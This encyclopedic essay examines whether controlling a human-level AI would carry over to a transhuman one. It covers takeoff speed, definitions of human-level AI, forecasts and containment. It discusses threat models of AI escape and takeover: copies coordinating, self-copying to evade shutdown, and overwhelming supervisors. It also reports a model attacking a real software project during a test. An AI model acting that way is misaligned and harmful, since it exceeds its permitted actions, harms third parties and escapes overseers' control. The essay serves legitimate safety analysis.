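# Does controlling a human-level AI mean we could control a transhuman one? The argument and its assumption of a hard takeoff

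## The claim, its two readings and the terms it uses

Under some proposals for making advanced artificial intelligence (AI) safe, developers would first build an AI about as capable as a person, study it under tight restrictions, and apply what they learn to transhuman systems, which would be far more capable than any person. These proposals assume, usually without saying so, that controlling a human-level AI means being able to control a transhuman one. Critics answer that an AI able to improve itself could pass through the human level so fast that holding it there would gain nothing. The claim that control carries over has two readings, and only one of them concerns speed.

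### Terms

A human-level AI roughly matches people across most intellectual work. It could do any desk job that a competent person does now, such as drafting a contract one week and tracing a fault in the payroll software the next, with comparable results. People dispute where that level lies. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of proposals for dealing with the dangers of advanced AI, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) prefer the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) because it does not presume a human-like mind. They mean a system that performs at or above the human level in a wide variety of domains, including ones new to it. This definition also covers transhuman AI, so statements about AGI in the older literature are not always about human-level AI.

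A transhuman AI, which most writers now call a superintelligence, is much better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. It would be as far ahead of human experts in physics, law, software and negotiation as chess programs already are of grandmasters in chess. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) set a lower threshold. It used "weak" transhumanity for a gap like the one between Einstein and an average person, "strong" transhumanity for a gap like the one between a human and a chimpanzee, and "superintelligence" for abilities enormously beyond the human. The size of the gap matters a great deal for control, because people do manage to supervise colleagues cleverer than themselves, but no chimpanzee supervises a person.

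Control means keeping an AI from doing serious harm whatever its goals are. A bank controls its clerks this way when it requires two signatures on every large transfer, because the rule applies whether or not a clerk is honest. Containment is the part of control that limits what an AI can reach or affect, for example by running it on a machine with no network connection, much as a bank might not give a clerk the key to the vault. Alignment means giving an AI goals that make it safe even when nothing restrains it, like a clerk who wouldn't take money from an open vault even if nobody else were in the building.

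Recursive self-improvement is AI improving the AI that does the next round of improvement. An AI that finds a better way to train AI systems for AI research is an example, because its successor will be better at finding the next improvement. Designing a better battery doesn't count, because it doesn't make the successor better at AI research.

Takeoff is the transition from human-level to transhuman AI, and the time it takes is called the human-level window. If the first human-level AI appeared in 2040 and the first transhuman one in 2050, the window would be ten years. In a soft takeoff, people have time to intervene. A hard takeoff is too fast for people to notice and correct errors, though writers differ widely on how fast that is.

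### From Good to the three scenarios

The statistician I. J. Good described the mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, which could design still better ones, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good's argument starts from a machine that has already surpassed every human, so it includes no estimate of how long the human-level window would last and is compatible with a long one.

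Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". As Gizmodo observed, people who quote the passage often drop this condition. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, ended the quotation just before the word "provided" in its *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*. The condition matters to the claim about control because Good was counting on the machine itself to tell people how to control it.

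Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001 for the same institute, then called the Singularity Institute. He wrote that a cautious futurist assumes a slow takeoff, with "months or years" before AI becomes transhuman, but a cautious engineer of safe AI should assume a hard takeoff, with "weeks or hours" ("days or hours" in the glossary) before it becomes superintelligent. He compared this to planning a toll bridge, where a careful accountant plans for half the expected traffic and a careful engineer plans for ten times as much, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. Yudkowsky thought a very fast takeoff was the most likely outcome, as well as the safer one to plan for. He also allowed that it could begin with an AI below human level, in which case the AI might spend hardly any time at human level.

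AGI researchers Ben Goertzel and Stephan Bugaj later sorted the possible futures into three scenarios, which Sotala and Yampolskiy used in their survey. In the capped intelligence scenario, something prevents every AGI from exceeding a predetermined level, and they all stay roughly comparable with humans. In a soft takeoff, AGIs become far more powerful than people, but slowly enough for people to keep interacting with them as this happens. In a hard takeoff, an AGI gains power extraordinarily fast and takes effective control of the world.

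Goertzel and Bugaj had reserved "hard" for a takeoff that lasts months or less. Sotala and Yampolskiy widened it to "a few years or less", arguing that even a few years might leave society too little time to react. Much of what Yudkowsky listed as a slow takeoff in 2001 therefore counts as a hard one under their 2015 definition. Two people can expect the same timeline but disagree about whether it is hard, or use the same term for different timelines. Sotala and Yampolskiy also doubted that soft and hard takeoffs are mutually exclusive. They thought a takeoff might look soft for its first ten years and then turn hard after a hardware breakthrough, by which time everyone would have relaxed.

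### Two readings of one sentence

The two sides of the dispute reason in opposite directions from the conditional "If we can control human-level AI, we can control transhuman AI."

The claim can support optimism or pessimism about control, depending on how it is read. On the transfer reading, methods that control a human-level AI will also control a transhuman one, so success with the weaker system implies success with the stronger. On the collapse reading, a human-level AI becomes transhuman so quickly that controlling the first requires being able to control the second. Someone who accepts this and sees no way to control a transhuman AI will conclude that a human-level one can't be controlled either, or not for long enough to matter.

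The speed of the takeoff does not settle whether the transfer reading is true. The reading could be false even if the takeoff lasted fifty years, because a method that depends on people reading and judging the AI's work fails once they can no longer follow it. It could also be true if the takeoff lasted an afternoon, because a method that works however clever the AI is would still work.

The collapse reading, however, depends on a hard takeoff. If transhuman AI arrived fifty years after human-level AI, a laboratory could safely control human-level AI for decades without knowing how to control anything stronger, so the ability to control transhuman AI would not be a prerequisite.

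Yudkowsky's case against transfer therefore does not depend on how fast an AI improves. He ruled out any solution that relies on the AI having limited intelligence or believing false information, because such solutions might work very well in the short term but would fail utterly in the long term. He again compared them to bridges. A minivan can drive over a bridge designed for tanks, but a bridge designed for minivans may not hold a tank. This is a good reason not to treat success with a weak system as proof of success with a strong one. It does not show that every method tried on a weak system must fail later, because some bridges turn out stronger than their builders needed.

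The collapse reading appears almost by itself in *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, an essay critical of the Singularity Institute (SI). Its author wondered why Yudkowsky insisted on an AI whose safety people could prove mathematically, when others might well finish a less rigorous design first. The author suggested that Yudkowsky may have thought a hard takeoff so overwhelmingly likely right after the first AGI that no other kind of AI could stay safe. Given that belief, it makes sense to insist on provable safety even if the plan is unlikely to succeed, because an imperfect method would get no second try. Without that belief, imperfect methods are worth considering again.

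### The critics' argument

Critics usually give the argument in a sentence or two. Written out, it needs five premises:

1. The first human-level AI will be able to do AI research, including research that improves AI systems like itself.
2. Each improvement will speed up the next enough to produce a hard takeoff: the AI will become transhuman before people can notice and correct errors.
3. Nobody will halt development at the human level.
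4. The methods that hold a human-level AI will not hold a transhuman one.
5. Neither people nor the AI working for them will find a way to make transhuman AI safe within the human-level window.

So unless developers know how to make a transhuman AI safe before they build a human-level one, controlling the human-level AI will not protect anyone from the transhuman one that follows.

The argument needs more than the hard takeoff in premise 2, though critics sometimes write as if that were enough. If the methods for controlling human-level AI also worked on transhuman AI, contrary to premise 4, the laboratory would still be in control however fast the takeoff was. A critic who defends the collapse reading therefore needs separate grounds for rejecting the transfer reading. Premise 5 also depends on more than speed. Three months is a short time for a committee of people, but how much safety research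 can be done in that time depends on how much of it the AI can do.

The conclusion is only that controlling a human-level AI would not help with the transhuman stage. Even if every premise were true, that control would still be worth something, because a human-level AI could do serious harm of its own.

### Four ways control at human level could still help

The simplest way for the claim to be true is for the methods that control a human-level AI to keep working on a transhuman one. This transfer reading contradicts premise 4. Its only assumption about the takeoff is that the methods stay in place throughout.

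Control could also give people time to learn from working with real systems, and that knowledge could carry over to a transhuman AI even if the control methods did not. Bieger (2015) argued that having concrete AGI designs, and being able to study their behaviour in complex environments, will help research on both safety and capability. A hard takeoff would undermine this use of control more than any other, because people need time to run experiments, understand the results and change course. Sotala and Yampolskiy accept that more time generally makes AGI easier to control, but they add that a soft takeoff could leave many AGIs spread throughout the economy, which would make a later hard takeoff more difficult to contain.

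Even a short window might be enough if the AI helps with the next step, which is what Good's forgotten condition amounts to. A human-level AI that runs fast and in many copies could do years of research in months. Anyone who makes this argument rejects premise 5 but need not reject premise 2. The difficulty is that people would be taking advice on controlling AI from an AI they control because they do not trust its goals.

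Finally, development might stop at human level, as in the capped scenario of Goertzel and Bugaj. If premise 3 is false and the cap holds, there is no takeoff and control at human level is enough. But the cap has to hold for everyone, because one laboratory's restraint does not stop another from going further. Sotala and Yampolskiy stress that a proposal must deal with most or nearly all AGIs.

Yudkowsky left some room for a "controlled ascent", a temporary delay in which the AI holds off from a hard takeoff while its programmers catch up. He thought the AI could hold off for a while, though he wrote that he would be "dreadfully, dreadfully nervous" throughout. He considered a permanent delay probably impossible to justify to the AI. His concern with justifying it reflects his view that, past a certain point, safeguards work only if the AI cooperates. A temporary delay would give the programmers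 time to learn, but it depends more on alignment than on control.

### The 2014 exchange

Several of these premises came up in a 2014 discussion on LessWrong, an online forum whose members have long discussed AI risk. In the opening post, *How to Study Unsafe AGI’s safely*, the poster imagined a government project around 2040, run like the Manhattan Project, that builds AGI before anyone can guarantee its safety. The poster argued that there could be "a critical multi-year period" before any runaway improvement, during which the project would build a series of AGIs of varying ability and design and learn from them.

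The poster reasoned that an AI needs three things to improve itself explosively: the ability to change its own code, resources such as time, data and hardware, and enough intelligence to make useful changes. People can restrict the first two. The poster thought the first AGI would lack the third, because prototypes are slow, fragile and less capable than later versions of the same technology. It would be "a Chicago Pile, not a Trinity", meaning it would resemble the experimental reactor of 1942 rather than the bomb test of 1945.

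A commenter objected that events might happen in a different order. The commenter argued that, short of copying a human brain in software, perhaps the only feasible way to reach human level is to build a weaker system that improves itself. That system would still be improving when it reached human level, and could pass it before anyone had the chance to stop it. This is the purest form of the collapse reading, in which nobody notices the system pass human level. The poster replied that people could freeze the process at any time and examine the machine. The commenter answered that freezing it often would prevent people from reaching human-like intelligence in a reasonable time, and that if they froze it only rarely they would miss the transition.

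Another participant doubted that the climb could start. If the weaker system is the best that humans can design and is still less intelligent than they are, the participant asked, how could it design something more intelligent than itself? The participant argued that inventing new algorithms probably already requires an AGI, and that solving logic problems five times faster than the best competitor would not make a program omniscient or godlike. Even a system that could improve its code might soon run into diminishing returns, and would still have limited hardware and limited knowledge of the outside world.

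The commenter answered first that evolution is far less intelligent than a human and yet produced humans, so a designer need not be as intelligent as what it designs. The second answer was that nothing suggests returns diminish right around human intelligence, so a process powerful enough to reach that level is probably powerful enough to go well beyond it. This answer is the better one, because anyone who expects a plateau at the human level in particular has to explain why. But it concerns how far improvement goes, and the poster's multi-year period depends on how long improvement takes. An AI might go far past the human level but need twenty years to do it. The appeal to evolution has the same weakness, since evolution was slow.

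Someone else asked the participants to imagine a hive of rather unintelligent bees that together build one artificial bee, which is far less capable than the hive. Human-level AI would likewise be built by a huge number of skilled people and their software. Together they already exceed any individual, so a machine equal to one person would add little to the effort at first. On this view, takeoff starts earlier and goes more slowly. This is a serious objection to premise 2, although it is weaker if a laboratory can run a million copies of the machine.

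Another commenter accepted that there would be years to work with but doubted that developers would use them for slow, careful study. Militaries have enemies and companies have competitors, so developers would put speed first. The poster pointed to the space race, in which both sides worked under pressure and still took safety seriously.

The people in the thread had no measurements and argued by analogy with reactors, bees and evolution, but they did find the point on which they disagreed. The commenter admitted that AGI might come through a very long sequence of small improvements, by systems that could not modify themselves, and that the period the poster described would then be "a real possibility". The poster did not insist that runaway improvement would happen.

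By 2026 AI companies were giving their models a growing share of the coding and research behind the next models, but people still did part of the work, so neither picture fits closely. Sotala and Yampolskiy had described a case like this and thought it misleading. While people and AI share the work, the human part limits the speed. Halving that part can at most double the speed, which looks manageable, but cutting it from half to one percent makes progress many times faster.

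## What counts as human-level

Both the claim about control and the critics' reply assume that AI will pass a point called human level. One objection is that no such point exists. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human" is not a usable standard. People differ in upbringing, schooling and access to tools, and nobody has settled which tasks to compare, how to add up abilities, or how much time and equipment to allow. People are also not fully general, since they fail at large sums that any computer can do. On this view, "human-level" is a loose social comparison and cannot serve as a definition.

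Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, an essay against building AGI, adds that intelligence has many dimensions. Even if we could define the human level for each ability separately, AI would be far above it in some and well below it in others. This matters in practice because a laboratory that promises to hold its AI at human level has to know when the AI gets there.

### Which people, which tasks, at what cost

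Whether an AI counts as human-level can depend on which people it is compared with. Two papers by researchers at the AI company Google DeepMind use different groups. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, compare an AI only with adults who have the skill in question, so an AI that writes English is compared with fluent, literate adults. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, use a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. Suppose that one adult in two hundred can program professionally. An AI that programs worse than all of these professionals could still beat the other 99.5 percent of adults, so it would rank near the top of a general sample but at the bottom of a skilled one. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025)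 lists a stricter definition, under which an AGI must surpass the smartest humans at every cognitive skill.

Whether an AI counts as human-level also depends on whether it is compared with one person or with many. In early 2025 AI systems reportedly scored between 27 and 35 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of extremely difficult questions, and Aguirre thought it quite unlikely that any individual could do as well. By November 2026 Anthropic was reporting 74.2 percent, with tools, for its model Claude Fable 5.2, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). A panel of specialists might still do better than the model. The panel is the fairer comparison for questions of control, because an AI's overseers work as an organisation and can consult specialists.

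Definitions differ just as much over tasks. Morris and colleagues reviewed nine definitions. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by "most economically valuable work", while Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel, who popularized the term, defined it by the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed five tests, including cooking competently in an unfamiliar kitchen, which a system without a body could not do. Aguirre mentions leaked documents in which OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as AI that earns OpenAI $100 billion. A popular enough product could earn that much without being able to do most people's jobs.

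Speed and computation also complicate the question of what counts as human-level. Burnell and colleagues measure speed separately from ability, partly because it depends on hardware, but they point out that a system that fixes a software fault in one minute is much more useful than one that takes six hours. Aguirre estimated that a model needs roughly 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> arithmetic operations per second to keep pace with a person reading and writing. He also estimated that OpenAI's o3 model probably used 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>22</sup> operations on each puzzle in ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning. A competent person solves such a puzzle in 10 to 100 seconds. o3 reached human-level accuracy on the puzzles, but to match that person's speed it would have needed about 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, at least ten thousand times as many as for ordinary text.

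These numbers are for models from 2024 and early 2025, but results still depend on how much computation a user pays for. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score from several tests, with 65. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) noted that the model tied with its rivals at 62 on a lower effort setting.

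Anyone who can pay for one copy of a model can also pay for many. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, Tomasik thought that an AI of human intelligence might be able to take over the world by spreading copies of itself over the internet, even without rapid self-improvement. Calling an AI human-level therefore leaves out much of what its overseers need to know, unless we also say how fast it runs and how many copies there are.

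### Three scales

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers proposes a three-level scale: "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is at least as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse. Transhuman AI lies between AI+ and AI++. The scale assumes that a single number can rank any two minds, which Chalmers adopted for simplicity and later dropped. He also deliberately leaves out speed. A mind of average intelligence that thinks ten thousand times as fast as a person still counts only as AI, although its overseers would be unlikely to consider it average.

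Morris and colleagues rate AI systems on performance and generality. An "Emerging" system equals or slightly exceeds an unskilled person. A "Competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one the 90th and an "Exceptional" one the 99th, while a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. A general system gets the rating it reaches on most cognitive tasks, even if it does much better on a few. They deliberately left open how many tasks "most" means, but guessed that the right share would be very high but below 100 percent, since people's abilities are uneven too. They sorted systems only into narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected to that and proposed five grades of generality instead.

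Autonomy has a separate scale in this scheme, running from no AI at all to an agent that acts entirely by itself. Greater ability makes more autonomy possible but doesn't require it, so a laboratory could use an Expert system only as a consultant that answers when asked. This separation is useful for thinking about control, because containment limits what a system is allowed to do without reducing its ability.

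Aguirre, by contrast, builds autonomy into the definition. He takes AGI to stand for autonomy, generality and intelligence, and argues that the danger comes from combining all three at a high level. His "full" AGI performs essentially every human cognitive task at or above the level of top experts, without help or oversight, which no living person can do. He places two kinds of system below it. "Human-competitive" systems work at the level of an average person, and "expert-competitive" systems work at expert level on most tasks with limited autonomy.

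| Scheme | Enters the human range | Matches or passes the best individuals | Highest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chalmers | AI: at least an average human | AI+: above the most intelligent human | AI++: as far above that human as that human is above a mouse |
| Morris and colleagues | Competent: median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks | Exceptional: 99th percentile of skilled adults | Superhuman: above all humans on a wide range of tasks |
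| Aguirre | Human-competitive: average human level | Full AGI: top expert level at essentially everything, acting alone | Superintelligence: above all human experts combined |

Under these schemes, two laboratories could both keep a promise to "stop at AGI" even if one stopped at the level of an average person and the other built something more capable than anyone alive.

### One model, several answers

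OpenAI released its model GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. Nine days later the research firm SemiAnalysis published results from GDPx, its benchmark of 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, biology, finance and law. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked Astra first overall but called it bad at software engineering. Noam Brown of OpenAI said Astra "surpasses top human intelligence in some domains". Mowshowitz reviewed the model and collected users' reactions, which were mostly negative. He agreed it could solve extremely hard problems but found it very poor at working out what the user wanted. He thought it most useful on tasks that the user has set up to require no wisdom.

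Whether Astra is human-level depends on the definition. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the language models of that year were already AGIs, because they handled so many subjects and kinds of task. Astra passes that test easily. It very probably also meets Chalmers's lowest bar, if hard written problems are a fair measure of intelligence. Its level on the scale of Morris and colleagues is less certain. Its performance on the professional tasks suggests that it is Competent or better, but Morris and colleagues also expect a general system to know when to ask a person for clarification, which is directly relevant to the fault Mowshowitz describes.

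Burnell and colleagues would give Astra a profile over ten mental faculties instead of a single grade. They count a score below the human median in any one faculty as a significant weakness. Misreading what a user wants looks like a weakness in social cognition, but this is an inference from one reviewer's account. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the available tests of social cognition, attention, learning and metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking). Astra is also a poor fit for OpenAI's definition, which requires a system to be "highly autonomous". It falls short of Aguirre's full AGI, which would need no help from the user.

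The same confusion had already arisen in September over its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026) reported that the release marked the beginning of the "AGI era". Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, replied that OpenAI had not officially claimed to have built AGI, and called the model "proto-AGI". He thought the public evidence did not yet show that it had human-level ability across the whole range of real life, or that it outperformed humans at most economically valuable work.

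Researchers call such uneven profiles jagged. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes areas of high competence right next to areas of high error, and a small change of wording can turn a good answer into a bad one. Such a model can be very good on average and still hard to use, because nobody can tell where it will fail. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) traces the unevenness to missing abilities, especially metacognition, which lets people notice a mistake and recover before it ruins the work that follows. This matters in long tasks, because if each of twenty steps succeeds 97 percent of the time and nobody corrects errors, the whole task succeeds only about half the time. Someone who is worse at each step but catches mistakes can easily finish more often.

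Jaggedness also limits what a laboratory can learn from tests. A model's good behaviour on a hundred tasks is limited evidence of how it will behave on the next, even if that task looks similar. An average score close to a person's doesn't reveal much about which tasks the model will fail, or which it will do far better than its overseers expected.

### What definitions do to forecasts

In July 2026, the median forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus was August 2028 for the first "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", which has stricter criteria. Much of the roughly four-year gap comes from the difference in definitions, since both forecasts come from users of the same site, though different people may have answered each question.

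In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts about the future of AI, published a far later date. Its definition requires an AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert expected such a system to arrive in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. That assumption makes the median earlier, because it excludes the probability that experts assign to a later arrival or to none at all.

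The definition does not explain the whole gap between 2028 and 2050. The institute asked selected experts, while anyone can forecast on Metaculus. When the institute put the same question to people with strong forecasting records, their median was 2047, three years earlier than the experts' median. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends tracking several abilities instead of one threshold, because a system that beats people in 80 percent of fields may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what the other 20 percent contain.

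Whether there is a human-level window, and how long it lasts, can also depend on the definition of human-level. Suppose two people both expect weakly general AI in 2028, the stricter kind in 2032 and transhuman AI in 2034. If one measures the window from the weaker system and the other from the stricter one, the first will expect it to last six years and the second two. They could then argue about whether there will be time to learn anything, even though they agree on every date.

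### Is human level a natural stopping place?

Yudkowsky sees no reason for progress to halt at human level. Chalmers argued for this view. He called a method of building AI extendible if people can easily improve it to produce a more intelligent system. Machine learning looks extendible, because someone who has trained a human-level system can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Copying a brain in software does not, since a more faithful copy is still only the same brain. But Chalmers thought that copied brains running on faster hardware would help people find an extendible method. Progress would stop at human level only if minds could not get much better, if there were no easy way to get from minds like ours to better ones, or if people's ability to build minds reached its limit at exactly that level. He found none of these very plausible, though he did not rule them out.

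The best reply is that the last possibility need not be a coincidence. Humans do the research, and designers may find it harder to improve a system as it approaches their own level. If Martians were building AI, their progress might slow down near the Martian level for the same reason. This gives some reason to expect a slowdown near human level in particular, and the 2014 LessWrong discussion had not offered one. But people have built chess programs that no person can beat, so designers can certainly build systems that exceed them in single abilities. The slowdown would also end once AI did much of the research, because the designers would then no longer be human.

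A newer version of the reply is based on training data. Language models learn largely by predicting text that people wrote, and people then rate their answers. Aguirre remarks that the models get much of their generality from the people who give this feedback. A perfect imitator of human writing would write like a human, and more imitation would not make it cleverer than its examples, much as a better copy of a brain would not be cleverer than the original. But imitation is only one way to train a model. Aguirre writes that for nearly any well-defined task, people can probably devise a score and train a narrow system to outperform them. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero surpassed human players at chess and other board games this way, and developers of general models now also reward correct answers in subjects such as mathematics.

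Training on human data is therefore most likely to slow progress on tasks where nobody can write down a score, such as judging what somebody really wants. Astra's profile fits that pattern, although one model is weak evidence. The replies make it plausible that some abilities will stay near human level for a while. They give no reason to expect all abilities to stop there, and a laboratory that wanted a pause at human level would still have to impose one.

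### What vagueness does and does not prove

If human level is a broad and uneven region, nobody can assume that AI is safe below it and dangerous above it. The order in which a system acquires its abilities may matter more than its average ability. Morris and colleagues give the example of an AI that becomes strong in chemical engineering before ethical reasoning. Its knowledge of chemistry might already be dangerous while its average ability is still well below a person's.

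The vagueness of "human-level" is just as damaging to plans for capped development, because someone has to choose which ability triggers the cap. If development must stop as soon as any single ability passes human level, the cap was reached when pocket calculators surpassed people at arithmetic. If development may continue until the last ability reaches human level, the resulting system could be far beyond people in everything else. A cap on the average score lies between these extremes, but a system could stay under it while being very strong in one field if it were weak in another. Critics who reject human level as the line where AI becomes unsafe therefore can't simply propose it as a safe place to stop.

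None of this shows that the passage to transhuman AI will be slow. If AI passed human level on a different day in each of the ten faculties listed by Burnell and colleagues, those days could be spread over ten years, which would give people time to study each change, or over three weeks, which would not. Either way, AI would have no single moment of becoming human-level, so the lack of one does not indicate how fast the passage will be.

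A strict definition can even shorten the window to almost nothing. The April 2026 review of AGI forecasting points out that "all tasks at human expert level" remains a coherent standard for a jagged system. But a system that meets it has only just reached expert level in its weakest ability, and it may have passed every expert in its other abilities years earlier. The first system to count as human-level would then already be transhuman in most respects. The collapse reading is nearly true under this definition, even without a hard takeoff, because most of the human-level window passes before the system counts as human-level.

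### Thresholds defined by function

An alternative is to ask whether an AI can do the particular thing that a premise requires, instead of comparing it with people in general. Chalmers restated the argument for an intelligence explosion in this way, without the word "intelligence". His version needs an ability G that amplifies itself, meaning that a gain in G brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to build systems that have G. People must be able to build a system with more G than they have. A large enough gain in G must also always bring some gain in another ability, H, that people care about. If nothing intervenes, G then explodes and H explodes with it. Chalmers's example was programming ability for G and some specific reasoning ability for H.

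The natural choice of G for the critics' argument is the ability to do AI research. Aguirre treats this as the critical threshold and expects fast progress once AI systems do AI research as competently as human researchers. Choosing this ability makes premise 1 more precise and excludes many irrelevant skills, since an AI that cannot cook or comfort a friend may still design a better training method. Developers can also test for it directly, and GDPx already includes recursive self-improvement among its fields.

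This threshold may come well before general human level. Like Yudkowsky, Chalmers allowed that self-improvement could begin below that level, though he knew of no clear example in practice. If so, a laboratory watching only for general human-level AI could miss the start of the takeoff.

A functional threshold is not completely precise either. AI research includes writing code, choosing experiments and recognising when a result is wrong, and a system with uneven abilities may write code brilliantly but be bad at spotting wrong results. Anyone who uses "able to automate AI research" as a threshold has to specify how much of the work the AI does alone, how reliably, and at what cost compared with human researchers. People can at least use laboratory evidence to argue about those numbers, and legislators who write thresholds into law will need numbers too.

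Premise 4 requires a different measure, because whether a control method works depends on abilities such as deceiving overseers and finding faults in the software that confines the AI. Chalmers stressed that abilities which go together in humans need not go together in artificial systems, so skill at AI research may be a poor guide to an AI's ability to defeat its safeguards. If an AI can do useful AI research long before it can defeat them, the laboratory has time to study and use it. That time may never come if the AI can defeat its safeguards first, even if it still falls short of human level by every definition in the table.

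## Whether human-level AI can be contained at all

The claim that control carries over to a transhuman AI depends on people being able to control a human-level one, and they may not be able to. Whether they can is easiest to judge if we assume that the AI never improves itself.

### The prisoner comparison

If an AI has only the abilities of a person, precautions like those already used on people ought to contain it. Many prisoners are cleverer than their guards, but most stay in prison because the guards have the walls, the keys and the weapons. Organisations also get useful work out of staff they can't fully trust. An intelligence agency knows that any employee might be a spy, so it limits the files each person can open and records who opened them.

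An AI should even be easier to contain than a human prisoner in some ways, because its developers can pause it, erase what it learned yesterday or run it again from the same moment. Rerunning it lets them measure how often it misbehaves in an identical situation, which nobody can do with a person. In July 2026 Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, tried to attack a real software project during a security test, and Anthropic later replayed the run from one point. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that the model began the attack in 83 percent of the replays, while the rates for three other models were between 0 and 13 percent.

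The first human-level systems might also be slow and expensive. A commenter on *How Deadly Will Roughly-Human-Level AGI Be?*, a LessWrong post from August 2022, suggested that for a few decades computers might run a human-level mind fifty times slower than a person. At that speed, an AI running all week would do less than three and a half hours of human work. The commenter expected somebody to spend a huge amount on training one long before it could run at a decent speed. It would also have fewer places to escape to than a human prisoner, because hardly anyone besides its developers would own enough hardware to run it. Another commenter thought the first AGIs might be less inclined than people to make long plans for gaining power, since evolution favored such plans in humans and AI training may not.

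But the comparison with prisoners assumes that the AI is in one place. The police can end an escape by catching the prisoner, but if an AI has copied itself to a second computer, shutting down the first leaves the copy running. Prisons also rely on inmates distrusting one another. A few dozen guards can hold a thousand people who would overwhelm them if they acted together, and copies of one AI may find it much easier to act together. The bank's rule that two people must sign for a large transfer gives little protection if both signers are copies of the same dishonest AI.

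### Danger without self-improvement

In *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* (2022), Soares and Bensinger explained why MIRI had spent so many years on self-improvement. They recalled that MIRI was answering people who thought AGI was impossible or would never exceed humans by much. MIRI meant the argument from self-improvement to show that a sufficiently intelligent AI would leave people far behind. The argument did not imply that an AI had to improve itself before it could do serious harm. A commenter disputed part of this history, because MIRI had once planned to build a self-improving AI.

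Soares and Bensinger thought that people might "fumble their way to AGI" that could do extraordinary things before it improved itself much. For example, its mind might be too complicated for it to redesign, but still good enough to invent nanotechnology that could kill everyone. This is a reason not to treat an AI as safe just because it can't improve itself. The example is less relevant to human-level AI, because no group of human scientists has come close to such an invention. An AI that managed it alone would be transhuman, at least in that field.

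*How Deadly Will Roughly-Human-Level AGI Be?* starts from their remark and asks what would happen if AI stayed near human level for a long time. Its author compared the AI to a colony of human minds copied into software. The copies could run fast, and because they would share the same values, they might coordinate extremely well. The author guessed that such an AI could kill everyone if it took over its servers and ran enough copies of itself. Running the copies might take much less computing power than training a more intelligent successor, so an escaped AI might be able to get enough of it.

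This guess is about what happens after containment fails. Someone could accept it and still think that a careful laboratory would prevent the escape, although the laboratory would have to succeed every time.

One commenter thought that a single AGI could very plausibly kill everyone, even without copying itself, if it had the abilities of an ambitious, charismatic and methodical person but inhuman motives. The commenter did not find history reassuring, because almost nobody like that has patiently tried to wipe out humanity. Somebody answered that such people have certainly tried to wipe out particular groups and that very few succeeded, but another participant thought the successes were more worrying than the failures were comforting. Those successes are a poor guide to what a contained AI could do, because the people responsible usually commanded a state or an army, and an AI confined to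 a laboratory would first have to gain that kind of power.

### What copies add

Holden Karnofsky made the argument from numbers in more detail in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He assumed an AI that can do anything a person can do working remotely from a computer, and set aside the question of why it would try to harm anyone. Training such an AI takes far more computation than running it. Karnofsky used estimates from a report by Ajeya Cotra to calculate that whoever trained the first one, in about 2036, could use the same amount of computation to run several hundred million copies for a year. That would equal 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population.

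The number of copies depends heavily on how much computation each one needs. If human-level work took ten thousand times as much computation as Karnofsky assumed, his several hundred million copies would shrink to several tens of thousands. Aguirre estimated a similar gap between the computation needed for o3's puzzles and for ordinary text.

Even that many would be a lot to supervise. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 copies each work nonstop at ten times human speed. In a thirty-day month, each copy would run for 720 hours and do 7,200 hours of human work. If a person works 2,000 hours a year, that is 3.6 working years per copy, or 36,000 working years for all the copies together every month.

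Under other assumptions, the number of working years done each month is the number of copies times their speed relative to a person times 0.36. Ten copies at one-fiftieth of human speed would do about 0.07 working years a month, or 144 hours, slightly less than one full-time employee. A laboratory could watch these ten copies closely. Checking the work of the 10,000 fast copies would take 43,200 people working full time, even if checking took only a tenth as long as doing the work.

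These totals overstate what the copies could achieve. Some work has to happen in order, and thinking faster doesn't speed up a chemical reaction. Copies of one model may also all miss the same mistake. Still, the laboratory would have to rely on spot checks or other AI systems, or run fewer copies.

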